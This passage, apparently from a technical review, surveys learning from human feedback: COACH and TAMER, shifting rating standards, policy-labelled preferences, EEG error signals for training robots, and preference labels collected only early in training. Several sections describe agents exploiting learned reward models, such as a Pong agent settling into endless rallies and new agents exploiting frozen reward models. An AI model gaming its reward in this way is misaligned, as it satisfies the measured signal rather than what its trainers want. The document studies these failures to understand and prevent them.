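MacGlashan and colleagues built a learning method around this kind of feedback and called it COACH, short for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans. In an ordinary actor-critic method, an "actor" chooses actions and a "critic" estimates how much better or worse each one turned out than expected. COACH puts the person's feedback in place of the critic:

change in the policy = learning rate × feedback × (gradient of π(s, a)) / π(s, a)

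Here π(s, a) is the probability that the policy takes action a in situation s, and its gradient is the direction in which to adjust the policy to make that action more likely. Positive feedback moves the policy in that direction, negative feedback moves it the opposite way, and no feedback leaves it unchanged. Dividing by the probability compensates for people seeing rare actions less often. If the feedback equals the advantage on average, these steps lead to a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve.

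Trainers cannot see the learner's probabilities and have to estimate them by watching. They also react late, typically by 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, so COACH applies each button press to slightly earlier actions.

Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, accepted the argument for advantage feedback but showed that COACH can go wrong with other kinds because it does not discount later rewards. In their example, going left earns 4 points now and 10 on the next step, while going right earns 10 now. A learner that values the next step's points at less than 60% of current ones should go right, but COACH goes left. They proved that a modified version converges whether trainers give the advantage, the immediate reward or a simple mark for right and wrong.

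An older method, TAMER, treats feedback as independent of the learner's current policy. According to *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021), it assumes that a rating depends on the quality of the action under some fixed, ideal policy. Like the museum's Mario agent, TAMER takes the action it predicts the trainer will rate highest.

TAMER produces a kind of reward model, while COACH produces only a policy, with no estimate of reward that another agent could use. COACH uses each reaction as it arrives and never stores a label, which is largely why it avoids the problem of shifting standards.

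TAMER can unlearn a behaviour when praise tapers off. Suppose it predicts a rating of 8 for staying still and 5 for moving forward, and moves each prediction halfway towards any new rating. The robot correctly stays still, and the trainer praises it with one press worth 1. The prediction for staying still falls from 8 to 4.5, which is below 5, so the robot moves forward even though the trainer praised it for staying still. Under COACH, by contrast, any positive feedback makes an action more likely.

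MacGlashan and colleagues produced this failure on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. It was supposed to stay put whenever it saw a pink ball and drive forward if it saw only a cylinder. They rewarded staying with many rapid presses, then taught it to drive towards the cylinder with no ball in view. When they put out both objects, the robot correctly stayed, but after one more reward it drove forward.

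They also trained the robot to do five things with each method. With COACH it learned all five, each in under two minutes, while choosing an action every 33 milliseconds. With TAMER it learned to follow the ball, to hide from it, and to approach when the ball was far away and retreat when it was near. It did not learn to travel back and forth between the ball and the cylinder, because learning about the cylinder made it forget part of what it had learned about the ball. It also did not learn to find the cylinder by first following the ball there, because TAMER could not apply one reward to such a long series of actions. The only trainer was one of the paper's authors, who deliberately reduced the feedback over time. The results are therefore better evidence of what COACH can do with a skilled trainer than of how well it would work with the public.

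MacGlashan and colleagues made a more controlled comparison with simulated trainers, running each method 99 times in a small grid. When the feedback marked actions as good or bad, TAMER did slightly better than COACH. When the feedback equalled the advantage, COACH did best, and 29% of TAMER's runs had still not improved after 100 episodes, though its median run caught up after about ten episodes. Shah and colleagues point out that TAMER should choose correctly if it can keep up with the changing ratings, because the best action always has the highest advantage. In the table above, the best action has the highest score in every row. Errors can arise when a learner combines scores from different rows.

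### Labels with the wrong sign

A stored dataset can easily combine ratings from different stages of learning. Suppose a recording of a whole training session contains ratings of +4.85 for the middle action, given early on when the learner usually took the worst one, and ratings of +0.15 for the best action, given late on when it was already a habit. A reward model fitted to these ratings would score the middle action higher, although the trainer preferred the best one throughout the session.

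The label for the middle action has the wrong sign for the later policy. If COACH applied the old +4.85 to a learner that already takes the best action, the update would push the learner back towards the middle action. Something similar would happen if researchers trained a good dog on the ratings that followed the bad walks. They would be praising a detour that the good dogs' trainers rated -10.8.

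The Robotaxi mapping can have the same error, because it assumes that people react to an event with the same range of facial expressions however the bus usually drives. Labels from a program that scores every clip by a constant rule avoid this error, which matters for the Atari experiments discussed later.

Ratings from a larger group of people seem to shift during training too. In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) reanalysed live feedback that 50 people had given on a continuous scale while each guided agents in three simple games for five or ten minutes. They picked out pairs of nearly identical moments at least 100 steps apart and found that the same person had often rated the two very differently. They attribute this to rising expectations, with people rewarding exploration early on and wanting results later. Inattention could also explain some of the inconsistency, and the evidence is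 mainly plots and selected examples.

Their remedy uses only the stored ratings. They take ten consecutive snippets, covering five seconds of play, and compare the ratings of every pair, which gives 45 comparisons. Rating differences smaller than 5% of the scale count as ties. A reward model learns from the comparisons and keeps training the agent after the person has left.

The three-action example shows why this could work. The middle action scores 5 more than the worst and 5 less than the best whichever action the learner usually takes, so comparing two ratings from the same moment cancels the baseline. In the games this cancellation is only approximate, because the snippets show different situations. Among the 15 people with the highest scores on cognitive tests, comparisons worked better than learning from the raw ratings in all three games. Among all 50 people, comparisons did slightly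 worse in one game. Pooling the outputs of 50 separate reward models gave the best results in every game, so shifting standards may have been a smaller problem than the noise in any one person's ratings.

### Storing the policy with the label

Another solution is to record which policy the learner was following when it earned each label. In principle, two labels that looked contradictory can then show the order of all three actions and the gaps between them. If the middle action is rated about +5 when the learner almost always takes the worst action, and about -5 when it almost always takes the best, then the middle action is worth 5 more than the worst and 5 less than the best.

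Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, developed a method along these lines for comparisons of clips. A clumsy driver may do better on a slow road because the fast one ends in a ditch, while a skilled driver does better on the fast road. If a learner assumes that every clip shows a skilled driver, it has to put the contradiction down to luck, and it gets the odds of ending up in the ditch wrong. Cho and colleagues therefore score each action by its regret:

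regret = V*(s) - Q^π(s, a)

V*(s) is the expected return from situation s under the best policy, and Q^π(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in that situation and then following the policy that produced the clip. A clip's policy label gives the probabilities with which that policy chose its actions. During training, the label helps distinguish a bad action from a good one whose benefit the policy would have lost through its later actions.

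They tested the method on six simulated robot-arm tasks, using clips from policies that succeeded about half the time and, in some datasets, adding clips from policies that succeeded about a fifth of the time. The main comparison was with contrastive preference learning, which also trains a policy directly from preferences but doesn't use information about which policy produced each clip. The method with policy labels had the higher average success rate in 22 of 24 combinations of task and dataset. With clips from both groups of policies and few comparisons, it averaged about 66% across the six tasks, compared with 40% for the method without labels.

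A larger system that learned a reward model from the same preferences, without policy labels, also did well. It averaged 58% on that dataset and beat the labelled method in 10 of the 24 combinations. On the datasets from the original work on contrastive preference learning, the two direct methods performed about equally.

Cho and colleagues also tried guessing the labels by assuming that each clip came from a policy that would always take exactly the actions shown. This reduced performance slightly when the clips came from policies of similar skill, but a lot when their skill levels varied. Anyone who may want to reuse preference data therefore has good reason to save the policies that produced it.

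However, no people took part. A trained program supplied the preferences, and its standards did not depend on which clips it had judged before. The experiment shows that policy labels can prevent confusion about which policy produced a clip, but not whether they can correct for a person whose expectations have changed.

In the dog experiment, the same program controlled the last walk in all three groups, so the policy label could not have distinguished the +9.8 from the -18.3. To tell them apart, a learner would have needed to know what each participant had seen on the first two walks.

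### Storing what the person expected

People's expectations can change which clip they prefer, even when the clips are the same. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, asked people to compare pairs of clips from a driving simulator. Both clips in a pair showed legal driving, but one was faster and left less room for error. Some participants had first watched a video of the car driving safely, some had watched one of it drifting across lanes and crashing, and some had watched neither.

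After the researchers removed inattentive participants and evened out the groups, each group had 46 people. Those who had watched the crash chose the cautious clip more often than those who had watched the safe drive (p = 0.015). The effect was small, the analysis used only answers given with extreme confidence, and the group that saw no video did not differ significantly from either other group. Still, it is reasonable to prefer caution from a car you have just seen crash, and that preference depends as much on the car as on how much you value your time.

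To include this belief in the preference formula, Dandekar and colleagues keep the Bradley-Terry form but replace each clip's reward with the advantage of its actions under the policy that the judge imagines the agent will follow. If designers know that imagined policy, they can try to allow for it, much as Lang and Forré do for evaluators who are mistaken about what happened, but estimating the policy is harder. The study asked people which skills the car still needed to learn, and a language model scored their answers for safety. Scores were lower after the crash video, so even a short written answer captures some of what a person expects.

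As a more direct fix, the researchers suggest collecting preferences during training and regularly showing judges what the current policy does. This would bring their beliefs closer to the policy on record, so a stored policy label would better reflect what they had in mind. The demonstrations have to be representative, because someone who hid the agent's failures could steer the preferences.

It is unclear, though, whether people should judge an agent by its current ability. According to Dandekar and colleagues, the ideal judge has in mind the best policy that training can produce. They simulated judges with different beliefs about how often an agent makes random moves near a cliff. When agents made such moves 30% or 50% of the time, the judge with the correct belief got the best results, because judges who expected steadier agents taught them to walk too close to the edge. When agents made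 random moves only 10% of the time, a judge who wrongly believed they made none did better than the accurate one.

Reactions can also change without any change in what the person expects the agent to do. In the REACT datasets, which Candon and colleagues recorded, people's faces became less active over a session. In the photography sessions, though, the decline was not steady. The robot performed four actions before each of six photographs, and people's faces became more active within each run of four. A correction based only on the time since the session began would miss this pattern. Candon and colleagues argue that models should take account of the whole interaction, whereas most look at a single frame or a short window. Their datasets make this possible because they record complete sessions, including the robot's actions and, in the Space Invaders study, the feedback players gave by keyboard.

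History can affect what it means when a person does nothing. Robots that learn from corrections often treat an uncorrected movement as an approved one. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 60 people each watched a robot arm place 64 coloured shapes into holes and could push the arm whenever it seemed to be going wrong. They believed that the robot was learning from them and that its successes would earn them extra money. The robot was actually following a preset plan, as the dog did. A "highly competent" robot headed for the right place in 75% of trials and an "incompetent" one in 25%. Some of the arm's paths took the most direct route, some made the destination obvious early and some disguised it.

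Wang and colleagues report that people let fewer of the competent robot's mistakes through, although the researchers had expected people to trust it and let more through. People failed to correct 2.8% of the competent robot's mistakes, compared with 11.3% of the incompetent robot's. They also needlessly corrected 9.8% of the competent robot's good placements, compared with 2.0% of the incompetent robot's. They stepped in earlier with the competent robot too. When the robot's destination was obvious, they did so after 13.6 seconds, compared with 14.8 for the incompetent one. The researchers suggest that people hold a good robot to a higher standard and give a bad one the benefit of the doubt. How clearly the arm signalled its destination did not significantly affect how accurately people judged when to step in.

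The paper's figures suggest that the labels for the two groups may have been swapped during the analysis. The incompetent robot had 48 planned failures and 16 planned successes. At the reported rates, people would have left about 21 of its trials alone, and about 5 of those, or a quarter, would have been failures, but the paper reports 4%. For the competent robot, the rates imply about 1%, but the paper reports 7%. Swapping the groups changes the implied figures to about 4% and 9%, much closer to the published ones. If the labels were swapped, people did let more of the competent robot's mistakes through, as the researchers had first predicted.

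Either way, the accuracy of people's corrections depended on the robot's record, so a learner should not give silence the same meaning for every robot. It also should not give silence the same meaning throughout a session with one robot, because participants missed more corrections in the first half of the session than in the second (p = 0.0095), although the robot was just as likely to fail in both halves and only the shapes differed.

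## Brain signals: from watching errors to correcting a robot live

A person's brain activity usually changes when they see a robot make a mistake, even if they keep a straight face. Electroencephalography (EEG) can record this change through electrodes on the scalp. Researchers call the response an error-related potential, and it takes less than half a second. In *Errare machinale est*, Chavarriaga, Sobolewski and Millán (2014) report that the voltage near the top of the head is higher about 200 milliseconds after a device's wrong action than after a right one, lower at 250 and higher again at 320. People produce similar responses, without any training, when they make a mistake themselves, when they watch someone else make one, and when a device gets their command wrong.

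The response seems to reflect surprise, since it appears when an outcome differs from what the person expected. Rarity can't be the whole explanation, because people still produced the response in experiments where 40% or 50% of a device's actions were wrong, although it was weaker than when errors were rare. Chavarriaga and colleagues also report that it tends to be weaker in people who only monitor a device than in people who control it, and *Error-related Potential Variability* (2023) lists awareness, embodiment and predictability among the things that alter it. A decoder trained on recordings might therefore fail in live use, because a robot makes fewer errors as it learns and a person who can correct it is no longer just watching.

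Most experiments still start with such recordings. The person watches a machine carry out preset actions, some deliberately wrong, while a decoder learns to tell from about a second of EEG whether the person has just seen an error. According to *Error-Related Potentials in Reinforcement Learning-Based Brain-Machine Interfaces*, this usually takes 20 to 30 minutes, and about 20% to 30% of the actions are errors. The researchers then connect the decoder to a machine, which can undo its last action when the decoder detects an error, or learn from the detection as a negative reward.

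The decoder is a reaction mapping that has to work from one noisy response at a time. In *Brain Responses During Robot-Error Observation*, Welke, Behncke and colleagues (2017) showed people videos of a robot arm pouring orange juice into a cup or spilling it, and of two other robots grabbing a ball or missing it. Their decoder distinguished errors from successes for most participants, but often only slightly better than chance.

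### From watching to playing

In *Classifier Transferability in the Detection of Error Related Potentials*, Kim and Kirchner tested whether a decoder trained on people watching a game would still work when they played it. Four people took part. The aim of the game was to move a cursor around obstacles to 20 numbered targets in order. In the watching version, a program moved the cursor along a preset route that included 99 wrong moves. In the playing version, people pressed the arrow keys, and 9% of the time the cursor went in a different direction from the one they had chosen.

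Each version took about two minutes, but players kept stopping to plan their route, so a round of playing produced only about 48 of these errors. Watching is therefore a much quicker way to collect examples.

The researchers measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of errors the decoder detects and the share of correct moves it recognises as correct. Guessing scores 50%, however rare the errors are. The table shows each decoder's score on people who were playing.

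| Person | Balanced accuracy, trained on playing | Balanced accuracy, trained on watching | Errors detected, trained on playing | Errors detected, trained on watching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 82% | 70% | 73% |
| 2 | 81% | 70% | 70% | 55% |
| 3 | 82% | 76% | 72% | 58% |
| 4 | 80% | 81% | 72% | 80% |
| Average | 81% | 77% | 71% | 67% |

The average loss is small, but it comes entirely from two people, for whom the decoder trained on watching missed more than 40% of the errors. Some of that loss may be due to having less training data, since this decoder learned from 99 errors and the other from nearly twice as many.

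Moving from watching to playing changed both the person's role and the kind of mistake they saw. Viewers saw a program take a wrong turn, while players saw the cursor fail to follow a keypress. The players' brain signals had no effect on the game. Kim and Kirchner had programmed the cursor's errors and analysed the EEG afterwards, so their result doesn't show how people respond to a machine that acts on the signals it decodes.

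### Robots that learned from live signals

Iturrate, Chavarriaga and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching brain-machine interfaces as an alternative paradigm to neuroprosthetics control*, used the signals to train the machine. Twelve people each taught a cursor that moved along a line, a simulated robot arm and a real robot arm to reach a target whose location only the person knew. To train the decoder, people first watched about 350 preset movements, 20% of them away from the target. They also did at least one practice run in which the device learned from them, and the researchers retrained the decoder if it had done worse than chance.

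In the main test, each device started with random moves. It received a reward of -1 when the decoder detected an error and +1 otherwise. The decoder was right about 74% of the time with the cursor, 73% with the simulated arm and 74% with the real one.

Such a decoder gives the wrong reward about once in every four moves, but a device can still learn from it. Suppose it is right 74% of the time for both good and bad moves. A good move then earns 0.74 - 0.26 = +0.48 on average, and a bad one earns -0.48. A device that tries both moves often enough will come to prefer the good one. In runs of 100 moves, the devices reached their targets 12 or 13 times on average, compared with about twice for a device moving at random.

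The decoder's accuracy held steady during these runs, even as the devices learned and made fewer errors. This is good evidence that a decoder trained mostly on preset behaviour can stay accurate when a learner's behaviour changes moderately. It is weaker evidence about a device that hardly ever fails, because these devices kept choosing at random at least 20% of the time and each run was short.

Iturrate and colleagues also tested the two arms on new targets. In the decoder's training, people had watched the arm head for targets at the top and bottom, and now they wanted it to go left or right. The decoder needed no retraining, and the arms reached the new targets about as often as the old ones. But like any reaction mapping, the decoder could score a move only after a person had reacted to it, so each arm started again with random moves and needed new reactions to find its target.

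In *Intrinsic interactive reinforcement learning* (Kim, Kirchner and colleagues, 2017), participants had a more active role, giving the robot commands as well as judging it. Seven people first trained a decoder by watching a real robot arm carry out preset actions, 11% of which were wrong. They then directed the arm with hand gestures for left, right and forward. They could choose the gestures freely, so no screen showed the correct action. The arm had to learn what each gesture meant from a reward of 1 when the decoder detected no error and 0 when it did.

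The arm chose correctly in 92% of its 60 actions per person, and the decoder's balanced accuracy was 90%. In a simulated version, also with seven people, the decoder reached 91% and the robot made significantly fewer errors in the second half of each session than in the first. The robots weren't learning from scratch, because the researchers had pretrained them on another person's gestures with perfect feedback. One person also tried the system without this pretraining, and the decoder still reached 85%.

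The figures for the real arm are based on only 34 mistakes across all seven people. The published detection rates imply that the decoder caught 28 of them. All six misses came from the two people for whom the robot made the most errors. In this system, a missed error does more harm than a false alarm because it rewards the wrong action, while a false alarm only withholds a reward the robot had earned. The researchers therefore checked two overlapping stretches of EEG and gave the reward only if neither contained an error signal.

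### "Online" accuracy from stored signals

A more recent study seems to show that decoders lose almost no accuracy in live use. Kim (a different Kim), Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a can and carry it past four obstacles. They used EEG from 12 people and tested each person's signals with a decoder trained on the other 11. For most people, the decoder was between 70% and 90% accurate in pretraining, and its "online" accuracy during the robot's training was similar.

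The arm received a reward of 1 minus the decoder's estimated probability of an error, plus rewards for finishing the task and penalties for collisions. In the last third of training, it succeeded 39% of the time. An arm with only the task rewards and penalties never succeeded in that period, and one with an additional, hand-designed reward for following a good path succeeded 54% of the time.

But the 12 people's EEG came from an earlier experiment in which they watched a different robot. Kim and colleagues replayed the recordings while the simulated arm trained, so the people never saw this arm. Kim's (2025) master's thesis on the same experiment, *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, describes this as using the dataset to "simulate streaming human feedback". The stable accuracy shows that the decoder can handle a stream of EEG segments. It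 can't show whether accuracy would collapse if people's expectations or role changed, because both were fixed in the recordings.

The experiment also could not measure whether the arm learned what those 12 people wanted. The researchers suggest that people prefer a robot to keep its distance from obstacles, but they judged the arm partly by how closely it followed a path that they had defined as ideal, and none of the 12 had expressed a preference about that path.

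A follow-up in November 2025 used the same stored dataset. Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, gave a simulated arm this reward at each step:

total reward = task reward + α × (0.5 - p)

Here p is the decoder's probability that the person saw an error, and α sets how much the brain signal counts. If p is 0.8 and α is 0.3, the signal lowers the reward by 0.09. The arm succeeded 22% of the time without the brain signal, 37% with α at 0.3 and 14% with α at 0.5. The earlier study used a slightly different formula, and the largest weight it tried, 0.7, worked best. A designer therefore can't assume that giving the signal more weight will help or hurt.

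It is also hard to tell what the brain signals contributed, because neither study explains how the researchers matched stored responses to the simulated arm's movements. The November paper describes streaming them "sequentially". If they came in a fixed order whatever the arm did, they contained no information about whether its movements were good. If a program instead selected responses to errors whenever the arm made one, the program had already judged the movement, and the EEG only added noise to that judgement. That setup would be a reasonable test of how much decoder noise a robot can tolerate. Neither setup tests live interaction, and both have a worse replay problem than the Mario study, where the trainers had at least been watching the game character whose behaviour they were judging.

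### When the robot misreads the person

In a live system, people can also react when the machine misreads their reactions. Salazar-Gomez, DelPreto and colleagues recorded such reactions in *Correcting Robot Mistakes in Real Time Using EEG Signals*, using Baxter, a robot that had to choose between two objects. A light showed the person which object was correct. Baxter then moved its arm sideways towards one of them, and the system collected 0.8 seconds of EEG. If the decoder detected an error, Baxter switched to the other object and displayed an embarrassed face.

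Seven people watched Baxter in an "open-loop" version, knowing that their brain signals had no effect. Five others took part in a "closed-loop" version, in which their signals controlled the arm. The researchers left out one of these five, who had been in a meditative state. They calculated the following accuracies after the sessions.

| What the decoder had to detect | Accuracy | Chance |
|---|---|---|
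| Error in Baxter's first choice, open loop | 65.1% | 58.9% |
| Error in Baxter's first choice, closed loop | 64.2% | 56.5% |
| Secondary errors of both kinds | 74.0% | 58.2% |
| Secondary errors after a correct first choice | 86.5% | 58.4% |
| Secondary errors after a wrong first choice | 83.5% | 73.2% |

Baxter's initial mistakes were about equally hard to detect in both versions. The comparison is rough because the groups were small and contained different people. Baxter's first choice was also wrong about half the time in nearly all the open-loop sessions, compared with 30% in the closed-loop ones.

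During the live sessions, the decoder could train only on blocks the same person had already completed, and it did worse than in the later analysis. Salazar-Gomez and colleagues plot the live score without stating a number, and Welke and colleagues describe it as around chance. Even with a decoder that scored 64%, Baxter would have chosen better by ignoring the person, because its first choice was right 70% of the time. The decoder's score was low partly because the researchers had set it to avoid missing errors, which led to more false alarms.

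The decoder's mistakes caused what the researchers call secondary errors. If Baxter reaches for the correct object and the decoder mistakenly detects an error, Baxter switches to the wrong object, and the person has a new reason to object. The same can happen if Baxter starts towards the wrong object, the decoder misses the person's reaction, and Baxter carries on. After a switch away from the correct object, the average brain response was about twice as large as after an initial mistake, and it varied less from person to person.

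Secondary errors were therefore easier to detect. A working robot couldn't identify the kind of misreading in advance, so the combined figure of 74% is the most useful. If Baxter had changed its choice whenever the decoder detected a secondary error, it would have chosen the correct object about 74% of the time, slightly more often than if it had ignored the person. But Salazar-Gomez and colleagues did this analysis afterwards, and Baxter never used these signals live.

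They attribute the stronger response to people being actively involved and knowing that the robot should obey them. This is plausible, but a robot that abandons the correct object may simply be more surprising than one that starts towards the wrong object. The open-loop sessions can't distinguish between these explanations, because Baxter reached in a single movement and never switched targets. Researchers could test the first explanation by showing the same changes of target to people who know they have no control.

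It may also be enough for people to believe they are in control. In the first block of each closed-loop session, the system had no working decoder yet and decided at random whether to tell Baxter it had made an error, to provoke secondary errors. If people's responses were just as strong in that block, researchers could collect secondary errors from preset behaviour by letting people think the robot was obeying them. MacGlashan and colleagues did something similar with the virtual dog, whose trainers believed they were teaching it.

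A robot that uses these signals has to work out what the person is objecting to. When Baxter wrongly switches, the person's second response is an objection to the switch, which suggests that the first choice was right. A learner that treated it as another objection to the first choice would learn the opposite of what the person meant. The EEG may help a little with this. In *Brain computer interface to distinguish between self and other related errors*, a decoder told errors from correct events 80% of the time, and could tell whether the interface or an agent had caused an error 65% of the time, compared with about 59% by chance.

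A decoder trained on people watching preset errors can detect their surprise at a robot's mistakes during live interaction, though it works much better for some people than for others. It can't learn from those recordings how people respond to being misread, because the viewers had no reason to think the robot was responding to them.

Using a live decoder may also change the person. In *Brain‐Computer Interface Training Fosters Perceptual Skills to Detect Errors*, people practised noticing when a cursor's path had rotated by 3 to 12 degrees. Their feedback included the live output of a decoder trained on their own error signals, and they became better at detecting errors. Someone who uses such a system for long enough may start reacting to mistakes they would have missed when researchers first recorded their brain signals.

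## Atari and simulated robots: preference labels collected only at the start

Several of the experiments above changed both what people saw and how they reacted to it. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues compared a system that collected preference labels throughout training with one that collected them all at the beginning. A program with constant preferences judged every clip, so the clips could change but the way they were judged could not.

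### The training loop

The normal system, described earlier, learns from comparisons of short clips while it trains. Its policy and reward model both start untrained and learn at the same time. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy by trial and error to earn more of the reward that the model predicts. Meanwhile, a judge compares pairs of new clips and can also call a tie or decline to choose, and the system refits the reward model to the answers. As the policy improves, the clips show better play and the judge's answers reflect newer mistakes.

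The agents never received the true score. In the Atari games, the researchers blacked out the score display so that the reward model couldn't read it. On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained on 700 comparisons performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. The seven Atari games were harder. In Enduro, a driving game, agents trained on human comparisons beat one trained on the true score, but in Qbert they never got past the first level. With 900 comparisons, made in under an hour, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips.

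Even this system collected many of its labels early. On the robot tasks, a quarter of the comparisons (175 of 700) used clips of the untrained policy, as did 500 of the 5,500 on Atari. The labelling rate then fell, reaching half its initial level after 2 million steps on the robot tasks and 5 million frames on Atari. The researchers wanted a usable reward model from the start, but they also needed later labels to keep it accurate as the agent's behaviour changed. For the same reason, they trained the Atari reward model on only the latest 3,000 labels.

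### Removing the later labels

Christiano and colleagues then removed parts of the system one at a time. One version used only labels collected at the start of training. They ran each robot task five times with 700 labels, and each Atari game three times, with 5,000 labels in the early-only version and 5,500 in the others.

They report that reward models trained only on early labels performed poorly, and that agents maximising the predicted reward could behave bizarrely. A shortage of labels can't explain this, at least in Pong. When the system spread its questions over training, 3,300 labels were enough to match or come close to an agent trained on the true score. With 5,000 early labels, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any. (With three runs per game, "sometimes" says little about how often this would happen.)

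The program always chose the clip with the higher true reward, so the worse results cannot be explained by tiredness or by expectations that rose as the agent improved, both of which may have affected people's reactions to the virtual dog. The cause must have been which clips were labelled.

The two versions differed in more than whose behaviour the clips showed. In the normal version, each answer could change the policy and therefore the next clips, and the system could select clips on which its reward predictors disagreed. Disagreement is much less useful between predictors trained only on clips of an untrained policy. But selecting clips this way didn't always help, so losing it is probably not the main explanation.

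### Endless rallies in Pong

In Pong, a player scores a point by knocking the ball past the opponent's paddle and loses one by letting it past their own. An untrained agent misses a lot of balls and hardly ever scores. When the program that labels pairs of clips compares one with a lost point to one in which nothing happens, it picks the second. From thousands of such labels, a reward model can learn that losing points is bad, but it gets almost no evidence about scoring.

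Suppose none of the early clips shows the agent scoring. The model learns to assign -1 to a lost point and 0 to an uneventful moment. The labels don't determine a value for scoring, so suppose the model assigns it 0, like any other moment in which the agent doesn't lose a point. The table uses invented numbers for a minute of play.

| Style of play | Points lost | Points scored | True reward | Learned reward |
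|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 10 | 0 | -10 | -10 |
| Endless rally | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Attacking | 2 | 6 | +4 | -2 |

The learned reward is highest for the endless rally, because attacking carries a risk and seems to gain nothing. An untrained agent that maximises this reward will raise both its learned and true reward from -10 to 0 and stop there, so the early labels help it. But an agent that already knew how to attack would unlearn it. Its learned reward would rise from -2 to 0 while its true reward fell from +4 to 0, which is over-optimisation.

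The model needs only a rough estimate of how good scoring is. If it gives each point scored a value of b, a minute of attacking is worth 6b - 2, which is positive when b is above 1/3. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a model with b at 1/3 predicts that the judge will prefer a clip with a point scored to an uneventful one only about 58% of the time.

New labels can easily provide this evidence. An agent that returns most balls will sometimes score by accident, and the system may then pair that clip with one of an ordinary rally. A model with b at 0 gives either answer a 50% chance. The program always picks the clip with the point, so refitting the model raises b, and attacking soon becomes worthwhile.

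This works only if the agent still scores occasionally. Once it has settled into a perfect rally, every new clip looks the same and every comparison is a tie. Asking more questions about its current behaviour then won't help, as with the car that never takes route C. The normal system avoids this partly by correcting the reward before the agent settles.

Another remedy is to compare the agent's behaviour with behaviour from another source. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) start with a hand-written reward function and correct it in rounds. In each round, they train a policy on the current reward and mainly collect preferences between its behaviour and a separate reference policy's. On tasks where agents exploit badly written rewards, this needed far fewer preferences than learning a reward from scratch.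 In Pong, a mediocre reference player that scored occasionally would be enough to break the ties.

### A program's early labels and a person's

The program could reward scoring only if a clip contained a point, but people can also reward a promising move. In Enduro, an agent has to overtake cars, which it seldom does by acting at random. The human judges tended to reward any progress towards overtaking, which is why their agent beat the one trained on the true score. Early labels from people might therefore have worked less badly in Pong, because a person who knows the game may reward a well-aimed shot even if the opponent returns it.

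On the other hand, people may only think of some criteria once an agent is good enough to need them. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), annotators watched pairs of robot videos and wrote their own criteria for comparing them. The criteria changed as the policy improved, so each round of labels concentrated on whatever the robot was currently getting wrong. Labels collected only at the start can't reflect those later criteria. An experiment with a constant program leaves out both effects, and it is hard to say which is larger.

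The timing of labels also seems to have mattered when Christiano and colleagues used human judges. Progress on one robot task was irregular because a contractor did not follow the usual labelling schedule. In the Atari games, agents trained on human labels often did about as well as agents trained on 40% fewer labels from the program. The researchers suggest this was partly because contractors worked at uneven rates, which could leave too many labels on a narrow range of situations.

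### Fixed labels from a wider range of behaviour

Christiano and colleagues concluded that human feedback generally has to be intertwined with learning and can't just come from a fixed dataset. Their experiment supports a narrower claim, because the fixed labels were for clips of an agent that could barely play. A fairer test of fixed data would use the same number of labels on clips of bad, average and good play, all collected before the new agent started training.

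*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar experiment with simulated feedback. The researchers took 10,000 clips from 20 stages in the training of expert agents, trained a reward model once, and used it unchanged to train new agents. With some types of feedback, the new agents matched the experts in three of ten environments. In other environments, including simulated swimming and four-legged walking, they did much worse than agents trained on the true reward.

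Fixed ratings from people have had limited success too. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026), seven people rated clips of a simulated arm that had to hold its tip on a target. The clips came from an earlier agent's 1,000 training episodes, so they showed many levels of skill. New agents trained on these ratings finished with an average score of about -28, compared with -45 for an existing rating method. But the rated clips averaged -13, so the new agents performed worse than the typical behaviour in their training data.

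Labels collected throughout one agent's training may also fail to prepare a reward model for the next agent. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), researchers froze reward models from successful runs and used them to train new agents. These agents never did significantly better than agents whose reward model was still learning, and they did much worse in Hero, Montezuma and Private Eye. A new agent can probably exploit the reward model in ways the first agent never tried. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023), McKinney, Krueger and colleagues found similar failures in other simulated tasks. The severity of these failures could depend on the design of the reward model and the mix of trajectories in the data.

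These results support part of the 2017 conclusion, because even varied labels can leave mistakes that only further feedback would correct. But some of the agents matched the experts, and other fixed datasets have produced new behaviour, so the results don't show that fixed labels always fail.

Varied clips can be hard to get. Metz and colleagues and Kharyal and colleagues took theirs from agents trained on the true reward, which nobody has in the cases where reward inference is most useful. Another option is to make the agent's early behaviour more varied. According to Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray (2024), in *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, the first questions in these systems lack variety because the policy starts out random, and a later method addressed this by training the agent without any feedback before the questions began. In Pong, such an agent might score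 a few points before anyone labelled a clip.

### Moving labels earlier without stopping them

Kharyal and colleagues also varied when labels arrive during training. They trained agents on simulated walking, running and standing tasks, with a program again supplying the feedback. They tested four existing methods that normally collect labels at a constant rate. The methods performed about the same or worse when labels were collected more often at the start and gradually less often after that.

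The researchers' method used the early-heavy schedule by default. In two of three tasks, it did about as well without either that schedule or a special way of choosing clips. Using both brought small improvements. The comparison with the four existing methods is less clear, because the paper is inconsistent about whether clip selection also changed for those methods.

These results suggest that collecting more of the labels early has a modest effect, which varies between methods, as long as some labels keep coming. They don't directly repeat the 2017 test, because none of the agents received all its labels at the start. They fit the earlier work, since the normal system of Christiano and colleagues also asked for labels most often at the beginning. Cho and colleagues say that methods that learn a reward model usually ask for most of their labels early, although their own method keeps asking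 throughout training. The 2017 finding still stands for labels collected only on an untrained policy's behaviour. Chatbot developers face a version of the same problem when they reuse comparisons of an older model's responses.

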